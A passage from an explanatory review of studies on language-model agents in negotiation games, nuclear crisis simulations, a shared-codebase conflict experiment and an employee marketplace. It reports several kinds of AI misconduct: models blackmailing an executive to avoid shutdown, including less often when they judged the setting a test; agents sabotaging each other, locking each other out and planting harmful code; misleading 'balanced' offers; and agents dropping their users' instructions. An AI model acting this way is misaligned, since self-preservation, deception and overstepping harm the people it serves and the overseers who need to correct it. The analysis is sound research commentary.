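A model's share also depends on its opponent. As a buyer facing a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 took only 37.9% of the surplus, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats this as a property of the pairing rather than a fixed measure of GPT-5.2's skill. In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models that addressed the same issue. Yale did not name the models or the winner in its notice, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

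A model can learn to get better terms without closing fewer deals. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the 30-billion-parameter buyer captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4, and it also closed more deals after training. Its deal rate against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not encountered before, rose from 60.5% to 75%.

### What agents do when they know each other's limits

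In theory, private information is one of the main reasons worthwhile deals fail. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested whether agents do better when they can see each other's exact values. They instructed ten recent models to maximise their own gains, and varied what the agents knew about one another while keeping the instructions and rules the same. In most of their experiments, all the agents were copies of one model.

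The effect depended on the model and the type of market. In the first type, two agents exchanged goods. Either they knew only which good the other side valued more, or they also knew its exact values. In the second, an auction, three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously, knowing either the ranking of everyone's values and costs or the exact amounts. The table shows the gains that the agents achieved as a percentage of the maximum:

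| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Exact values can reduce the total gain from an exchange. Suppose that A has plenty of crates and B has plenty of pallets. A values a crate at 1 and a pallet at 3, while B values a crate at 5 and a pallet at 1. If they swap two crates for two pallets, A gains 4 and B gains 8. If A instead gives one crate for two pallets, A gains 5 but B gains only 3, so the total falls from 12 to 8.

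If A knows only that B prefers crates to pallets, it can be sure that B gains from swapping one pallet for one crate. It cannot be sure that B would give two pallets for one crate, because B might value a crate at only 1.5 pallets and would then lose. Once A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain from the two-for-one trade.

Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raise the proposer's gain but reduce the other side's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 such offers per negotiation when it knew only the ranking and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

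Models that had struggled to find good trades benefited from knowing the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, made better proposals, and both sides gained more. Good trades were also harder to find with ten goods instead of two, because there were far more possible exchanges, and nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains when they knew the exact values. Disclosure had hurt GPT-5.1's results with two goods, but with ten it raised total gains from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

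In the auctions, the prices that buyers offered and sellers asked for were too far apart. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, those prices still ranked buyers and sellers in an order that could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, so finding the right partners was not the problem. With exact information, sellers in all ten models asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten offered prices further below what the goods were worth to them.

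Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If the buyer bids 75 and the seller asks 45, they trade at the midpoint of 60 and gain 20 each. But if each uses what it knows about the other's limit to try to claim most of the surplus, the buyer might bid 50 and the seller ask 70. They then fail to trade and lose the whole surplus of 40, just as A and B can lose the rebate when they make simultaneous demands.

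The losses occurred mostly in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. Nine of the ten models completed fewer trades in these markets when they had exact information. Exact information also reduced auction performance when different models were paired, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points in all six pairings of four models.

### The power of the last offer

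Erdogan and colleagues also studied bargaining over a single item, with two, four or six messages. Here, exact information made agreement more likely for some models but left the terms much less equal. In the less informed version, the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed. The researchers measured balance with a scaled version of the Nash product:

W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

Here, v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal division of the surplus scores 1, as when v is 80, c is 40 and p is 60. With the same v and c, a price of 78 gives the seller 95% of the surplus and scores 0.19.

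With six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 agreed in 80% of negotiations when they knew only that a profitable deal existed, and in every negotiation when they knew each other's exact limits. But the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The exact information removed the impasses, as the theory of private information would suggest, but it also allowed one side to take nearly everything.

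That side had usually started the negotiation. The final message could only accept or reject, so the starting agent always had the last chance to make an offer. With exact information and no penalty for delay, a strict payoff maximiser in that position could refuse every earlier proposal and then ask for almost the whole surplus, because the other side would gain by accepting even a small remainder.

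GPT-5.1 came very close to this prediction when the negotiation allowed only one offer and one response. As a seller with exact information, it took an average of 97.3% of the surplus when it started and 0.4% when it responded. Grok 4.7 still took 98.7% as the starting seller with six messages. Other models moved towards equal terms in longer conversations. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, although in theory the starting agent has the same power in both cases.

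GPT-5.1 also used its last offer more aggressively when it knew the other side's limit. In six-message bargaining, it made an offer on the fifth message in 56.7% of negotiations when it had exact information about that limit and in 16.7% when it did not. In about three-quarters of the fully informed cases, it demanded more in this last offer than in its previous proposal. In one of the exchange negotiations, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although the change raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on more equal terms.

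Limiting what the agents know can prevent such losses, but it also makes good trades harder to find. Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a mediator that proposed whatever deal would maximise the total value, subject to both sides' acceptance. This produced nearly the largest possible gains in the same exchange markets where direct negotiation had gone better with less information. The mediator's objective counted both sides' gains, so using the information against either side would not have advanced it.

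### One greedy party among six

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes games in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport, with five issues to settle and 720 possible deals. Each party has its own secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal normally needs the support of five parties, including the project's proposer and the party funding it. Only about 55 deals meet these conditions.

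The researchers varied how much weight an agent should give to the others' scores. They described the aim as choosing the deal π that maximises:

f(π) = w₁S₁(π) + w₂S₂(π) + … + w₆S₆(π)

S₁ is the agent's own score, the other S terms are its estimates of the other parties' scores, and the w terms are weights. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, and a greedy agent gives it far more. Suppose one deal gives an agent 80 points and the other five parties 50 each, while another gives it 60 and the others 65 each. With equal weights, the second deal has the higher total, 385 to 330. If the agent's own score counts ten times as much, the first does, 1,050 to 925.

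An agent told to sabotage the talks would score higher with no deal than with any deal. In one version, it also had a target, whose score counted against its own. The researchers told it to isolate the target by pushing for deals that the target would oppose but others might support. In every version, the researchers gave the agents these aims in ordinary language rather than as a formula to calculate.

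A single agent could change how the whole group negotiated. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that compromising agents sometimes shifted towards the greedy agent's demands, which rewarded its greed. A saboteur could sometimes form a coalition against its victim. The greedy agent could succeed without making threats because the other agents had been told to accommodate different interests and did not know that one party was following different orders.

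The agents were GPT-4 and other models of that period, so the results may not carry over to current models. Jorge Carrasco Pollo and colleagues have since prepared a replication, due to appear in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026).

### Whether the models pursue the payoff they are given

These results may not be good evidence about payoff maximisers. A language model may change its behaviour when the prompt changes, recognise a famous game from its training data, or negotiate too poorly to pursue the stated payoff. In any of these cases, a generous offer would not reflect a strategy or a stable habit.

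Some of the evidence supports this objection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed only the reasoning steps requested in the prompt, GPT-4 agents reached a five-party deal in anywhere from 15% to 81% of games. GPT-3.5 agents often could not tell whether a deal was acceptable. Depending on the prompt, 19% to 27% of their proposals fell below their own minimum, compared with less than 4% of GPT-4's proposals with the same kinds of prompt.

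Newer models still make some errors of this kind. In Erdogan and colleagues' study of single-item bargaining, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about the other side. It did have the figure for its own value or cost, so this was a mistake rather than a reasonable risk. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to buy an iPhone for $500. The agent negotiated a discount from about $1,000 and then committed the user to paying $900.

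The result of the MIT competition is less likely to come from one unusual prompt, because the competition included hundreds of prompts by different people. But those prompts differed in strategy as well as wording, so the competition doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Style also seems to matter less in some settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that instructions to be friendly or aggressive made little difference in a marketplace where Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of Anthropic's employees.

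Qian and colleagues invented a new game and assigned random values to the chips, so the models could not have memorised a solution. Abdelnabi and colleagues also wrote new games with new scores. Erdogan and colleagues used more familiar formats, including an exchange game adapted from Bianchi, Chia and colleagues. GPT-5.1's almost perfect textbook behaviour in the one-offer game could therefore partly reflect descriptions of such games in its training data.

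Measuring the offers as well as the outcomes is the best protection against confusing poor bargaining with cooperation. Erdogan and colleagues calculated the value of the best proposal in each exchange separately from the value of the final deal, which shows whether the agents failed to find a good trade or found one and then moved away from it. Qian and colleagues could similarly identify proposals that would have cost the proposer money, which would not have been visible from the final totals alone.

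These checks suggest that the accommodating behaviour of prompted models is real but easily changed. With the same instructions, GPT-5.1 as the starting seller in the one-offer game took 68.8% of the surplus when given only the information that a profitable deal existed, and 97.3% when given the buyer's exact value. The lower share may mostly reflect caution about how much the buyer would pay.

Training can also remove concessions that come from mistakes. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reinforcement learning reduced the 30-billion-parameter buyer's rate of price overshoots against the GPT-5.4 seller from 32.4% to zero. The buyer's task stayed the same, but a seller that had profited from its errors would have found it much harder to exploit after training.

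## Crisis simulations with language-model agents

In a crisis simulation, each agent leads or advises a state and chooses from a list of actions that usually ranges from talks to war. The agents can also harm each other, whereas the worst outcome for an agent in the negotiation tests was a bad deal or no deal.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for different nations while another model described the consequences. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared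 models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices changed with details of the scenario.

Later work found that agents can become more tolerant of harm as a crisis continues. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A score for the civilian casualties the agents would accept rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models also differed, with Llama 3.1 ordering an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

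### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had larger conventional forces.

In every turn, each agent assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both actions took effect at the same time, so neither agent could see the other's action before choosing its own.

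The agents chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The others ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000, but the agents saw only written descriptions of the actions.

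In each turn, the agent whose action scored as more aggressive gained territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and an agent that got 5 points ahead won outright. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the agent that held more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also added accidents to simulate miscommunication and technical failure. Whenever an agent chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. Only the agent whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

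### How far the agents escalated

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four escalation levels. Tactical use means a nuclear strike on a military target, and a strategic threat means a threat against cities.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
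| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying the agents are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

That figure probably overstates how often the agents used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action with a score of 450 or more as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities. An agent that made such a threat without using a nuclear weapon would still count as having used one.

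Counting games also gives a more alarming percentage than counting decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two agents made about 32 choices between them. If each choice had a 5% chance of reaching the tactical level, about 81% of games would reach it at least once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical level at most 11% of the time.

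No agent chose any of the eight concessions, though losing agents sometimes became less violent. The mildest action any agent took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the game's rules. A concession scored lower than doing nothing, so it lost more territory. Fearon's model of war allows for deals that benefit both sides, but in Payne's game one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the agents could not end the game by agreeing on a division. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but the side with more territory still won. The game can therefore show how far agents will go to win, but not whether they would reject a settlement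 that was better for both sides.

### Signals and threats

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. When actions and signals differed, Claude more often went further than it had signalled, and GPT-5.2 more often did less. At low levels of escalation, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals. But between 200 and 500 on Payne's scale, 70% of its actions went beyond its signals, and above 500, 60% did. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

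The scale may have produced part of this pattern. Payne treated a signal and an action as a match if their scores were within 50 points. All the conventional actions lie between 3 and 100, so an agent that announced a diplomatic protest (3) and then carried out border incursions (50) still counted as a match. The nuclear actions are up to 150 points apart, so a single step beyond the signal usually counted as a mismatch. If Payne used the same measure at every level, Claude would have looked less reliable at high levels even if its tendency to go beyond its signals had not changed.

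Accidents could also look like deception. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but an accident turned it into full nuclear war (1,000). Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint.

The timing of the signals limits what the game can show about commitment. According to one of Payne's appendices, each agent saw its rival's signal only in the following turn, although another passage describes signals as communication within a turn. A signal that arrived a turn late could shape an agent's reputation, but it could not make the rival yield in the turn it was sent, whereas a visible commitment in the loading-dock game can.

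Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at the tactical level and above, the paper reports a rate of 18% in the main text but 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. The agents made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them.

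Threats usually failed, but these figures don't show that they made matters worse. After the other 73% of explicit threats, the opponent either escalated or carried on as before, and Payne does not report how often each happened. Nor does Payne compare these turns with turns in which nobody made a threat. A de-escalation rate of 27% would suggest that threats helped if the rate without threats was 15%, but that they did harm if it was 40%.

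The results support the theory's emphasis on credibility. GPT-5.2 often had the larger nuclear force in the open-ended games, but this did not help it because its rivals came to expect it to hold back.

### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. GPT-5.2's median highest action rose from 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 in games with a deadline, which lies between a threat against cities and a final warning.

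In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won. Payne suggests that training on human ratings of its answers gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

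Game theory predicts a similar change without assuming anything about GPT-5.2's training. Retaliation deters an attack only if the attacker gives enough weight to later turns, as with price cuts in the pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues. On the last turn of Payne's game, a victim has no chance to respond, so the threat of retaliation can't deter the attack.

A rule that rewards only winning also encourages gambling. Suppose an agent is behind on the last turn. A nuclear strike would give it a 30% chance of winning but a 5% chance of causing full nuclear war. If its payoff function gives 1 for winning and 0 for anything else, the strike is worth 0.3 and restraint is worth 0. If the function also counts full nuclear war as −20, the strike is worth 0.3 − 1, or −0.7, and the agent should accept defeat.

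Commitment explains less of the deadline effect. GPT-5.2 did not visibly commit itself to a strike. Its rivals often predicted restraint because it had shown restraint before, and Gemini dismissed one of its warnings as a bluff shortly before the attack. A surprise attack can win territory, but it cannot persuade an opponent to back down beforehand. The deadline also did not give either agent the bargaining power of making the last offer, because both moved at the same time.

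The evidence for the effect comes from few games. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games and lost all four open-ended games. If its six wins had been spread at random over those 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of the deadline games but only one of the open-ended games. However, it lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three deadline games against it, so a weaker opponent cannot be the whole explanation.

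A more serious problem is that the deadline games used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended scenarios concerned an alliance and a shift in power between the two states. The prompts in three of the four deadline scenarios also steered the agents towards nuclear weapons. One prompt warned that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

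The competition for minerals is the clearest case, because its prompt had a deadline but did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice, and both times it reached the tactical level and won. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which he did not enforce a deadline. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, even though the prompt made survival depend on striking first. Comparing the scenario with and without an enforced deadline is closer to a proper test of the deadline's effect, but Payne does not say how many earlier games there were.

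### What the agents were trying to achieve

Payne never gave the agents an explicit objective. He assumed that they would seek the security of their state, roughly measured by power or territory. But the prompts described the consequences of weakness in detail. In the alliance scenario, backing down would drive allies away, and in the competition for minerals, the side with less territory at the deadline would get nothing.

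The models appear to have pursued different aims. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it wanted to reverse its losses "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". In another, Claude wrote that it would accept a high risk of escalation because looking weak would be a strategic disaster. An agent that wants both to hold territory and to avoid nuclear war can reasonably accept less territory, so GPT-5.2's defeats were not necessarily mistakes, even though they were failures by the game's measure.

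The same scenario could also turn out differently depending on which models played it. When Claude played against Gemini in the alliance scenario, the crisis escalated to threats against cities, and the game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games, but they suggest that the rules alone did not force the agents to escalate.

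Accidents made the outcomes more extreme. Three games ended in full nuclear war, which Gemini chose deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) and a campaign of tactical strikes (725), but accidents turned both into full nuclear war. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. At a risk of 10% per move, an agent that makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident.

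GPT-5.2 still chose actions that carried this risk, so the accidents are relevant to how dangerous its behaviour was, but they are not evidence that it was willing to choose full nuclear war. No agent ever told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although Payne had prompted the agents to consider it. Their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, much as in the spirals Jervis described.

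Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like Payne's provide evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They do not find the escalation surprising, because the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been published on ending a nuclear war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts could therefore learn to escalate without maximising any payoff. Panda and Reddie consider this plausible but concede that it is uncertain.

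### Telling a model to win

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a more explicit objective, telling each in its prompt that its leadership expected it to win a game about control of a resource. Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons and made a single choice, in the last of ten rounds. A launch guaranteed victory, the other side could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention casualties.

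Touchent varied how well the model's side was doing. In the losing case, only a launch could bring victory. In the winning case, the model's side was far ahead and would have won without one. The table shows how often six of the models launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs in each case:

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
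| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other three models, from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched in at least 83% of runs in every case. An agent that values only victory should launch when it would otherwise lose, and all the models except Haiku usually did. In the winning case, a launch could at most remove remaining doubt about victory, yet GPT-5.2 launched every time. This complicates Payne's explanation that certain defeat overcomes the model's restraint, because GPT-5.2 was not facing defeat. It had been told to win, was making the final move, and faced no retaliation.

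Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. This may have made the models more willing to launch, and a launch in a board game is weak evidence of what the same model would advise in a real crisis.

Language also had a large effect on some models. When the prompt was in Japanese instead of English, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% in the level case and from 40% to zero in the winning case. Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. In the winning case with an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, compared with 40% when given no instruction about reasoning.

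The rules and the stated aim were the same each time, so a fixed payoff function that counts only victory cannot explain these differences. Sonnet sometimes seems to have given weight to harm that the prompt left out. In the winning case in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral terms and in 11 of the other 17. This does not show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced both together.

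### Whether models repeat their answers

If one extra instruction can change a model's choice this much, a single run is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Jensen and colleagues therefore asked eight models every question five times, with the answer options in random order. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern crisis escalation and 25 each concern arms control, preventing another state from getting nuclear weapons (non-proliferation), and deciding whether to build them (proliferation). They varied the states and added sentences to the scenarios, collecting about 380,000 answers.

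In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

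These rates are far below those in Payne's games, but the tasks are very different. Payne's agents fought a long contest against a rival and gained ground by acting more aggressively than the rival did. In the benchmark, a model gives one piece of advice, no opponent responds, and no answer earns more points than another.

The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, although at least four agreed for 67%. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model did this for 42% of prompts, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from such prompts. If two officials each asked it the same question once, one could be advised to make a nuclear threat and the other to do something much milder.

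Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with all five runs agreeing for 72% of prompts. It also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, so consistency does not guarantee restraint. Agreement was higher outside the escalation scenarios, at 65% for arms control, 63% for non-proliferation and 99% for proliferation, where almost every answer was against building nuclear weapons.

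Jensen and colleagues also tested the kind of pressure in Payne's prompts by adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Such wording may have contributed to GPT-5.2's escalation in Payne's deadline games, but an effect of four points would explain little of it.

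The models' answers depended more on which state they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect actual policy rather than bias, because some states rely more on nuclear threats than others. When advising China, for example, the models often cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

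A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its answers about agreements. Gemini chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate in 69% of its arms-control answers. The limited choice of answers may explain part of this, because a model that would cooperate only if the other side did the same will look uncooperative if it can answer only yes or no. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

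### Blackmail by a single agent

In these crises, the agents represented states. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether a model would blackmail an individual. The model had a goal to pursue and managed email for a fictional company. From the messages, it learned that an executive intended to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It could then threaten to reveal the affair unless he changed his plans.

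Several leading models from different developers resorted to blackmail in most runs of the main version of the simulation, while others rarely did. Some models blackmailed when they faced replacement but their goal was not threatened, and some did when the company's plans conflicted with their goal but nobody intended to replace them. Blackmail almost disappeared when neither pressure was present.

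This kind of threat has the same weakness as A's threat to withhold delivery data. Once the shutdown had gone ahead, the agent would gain nothing by exposing the executive. He might give in anyway, because exposure could harm him so much that even a small chance of it would matter. Anthropic measured whether the models attempted blackmail but did not test whether it would have worked.

Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models rarely or never use blackmail in this scenario. Better training is one possible reason, but newer models may also be more likely to recognise a well-known test. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much less often when it described the situation as a test than when it described it as real.

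The main objection is that the scenario left the models few other ways to protect their goals. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the alternatives, so the rates are a poor guide to how often blackmail would occur in ordinary office work, where an agent could usually raise its concerns with someone else or propose a compromise. Even in the test, though, the models could have accepted the shutdown and let their goals fail, but several usually chose blackmail.

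## Conflicts and deals in shared software systems and markets

Agents can come into conflict without negotiating when they work on the same system with incompatible instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each had to rewrite an application's server-side Python code in a different programming language. All three were copies of one Claude model, each working from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 trials with every model.

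### From interference to sabotage

Only one version of the program could be in service at a time, so an agent that installed its own version displaced another's. The other agent saw only that its work had disappeared. Every model quickly assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing it. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' more and more aggressively. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent.

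The pattern resembles the spiral that Jervis described between states, except that the agents' aims really did conflict. Each agent had been told only to finish a migration, not to fight, but other agents' programs were an obstacle, much as the rival in the game Gathering was an obstacle to an agent collecting apples.

Missing information seems to have caused much of the damage. In many of the trials that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes left in the shared code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. Repeating the trials with agents that know about one another from the start would test this explanation directly.

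Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. In a truce, all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. The rest were unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 trials (98%) ended in a truce. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved. Most trials with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

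These endings make Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was, because a truce rate, like a count of completed deals, leaves out the harm done before the settlement. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before settling the conflict, and in some trials they then reversed the lockout and agreed a truce. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

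Anthropic concludes that restraint does not increase with capability, because a model that is better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. The lockouts support this. But the experiment covered only a handful of models from one company, and the newest had by far the best record of reaching a truce, so the results are weak evidence that capability and restraint are unrelated in general.

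### A contest that favoured its proposer

In several trials, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament. They ran a version of the program in each language, compared their performance, and kept the best one. In one case the Rust agent proposed the tournament after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It described the idea to itself as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

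A strict payoff maximiser in the losing agents' position might well have refused the contest. If each agent values a win for its own language at 1 and any other outcome at 0, a contest that Rust wins nine times in ten is worth 0.05 to each of the other two, who are equally likely to win otherwise. Continued fighting might give each agent a one-in-three chance of winning but halve the value of a win by damaging the system, which makes it worth about 0.17. Drawing lots would be worth 0.33 to all three. The losers' agreement suggests that they either cared about something outside their instructions, such as a working system, or misjudged their chances.

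*AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents' deal dropped the requirements of two of the three users. Whether the delegation failed depends on what the users wanted. Someone who cared mainly about a fast, reliable program might have been content with Rust, but the agents made the deal without finding out.

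Making agents stick more firmly to their instructions would not be a simple remedy. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that agents trained to defer to a group may collude, while agents trained to pursue their own task too eagerly may fight over small differences in their instructions. Both failures occurred in the codebase experiment, sometimes within one trial.

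The rates do not measure how often such conflicts happen in use. Anthropic deliberately assigned incompatible tasks and gave the agents enough control over the shared server to lock one another out. With narrower permissions, many of the tactics would have been impossible. The company says the experiment was inspired by behaviour it had observed in real deployments, but it gives no figure for how common that behaviour is. Each group also contained three copies of the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand one another's offers. A Mythos 5 agent that proposes a truce to another company's agent may get a different reply.

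### Buying and selling for colleagues

Markets give agents more room for a deal, because both sides can gain from a trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and closed deals without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees then exchanged the items.

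Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Because this assignment was random, differences between the two models' results are unlikely to come from differences between the people or their goods.

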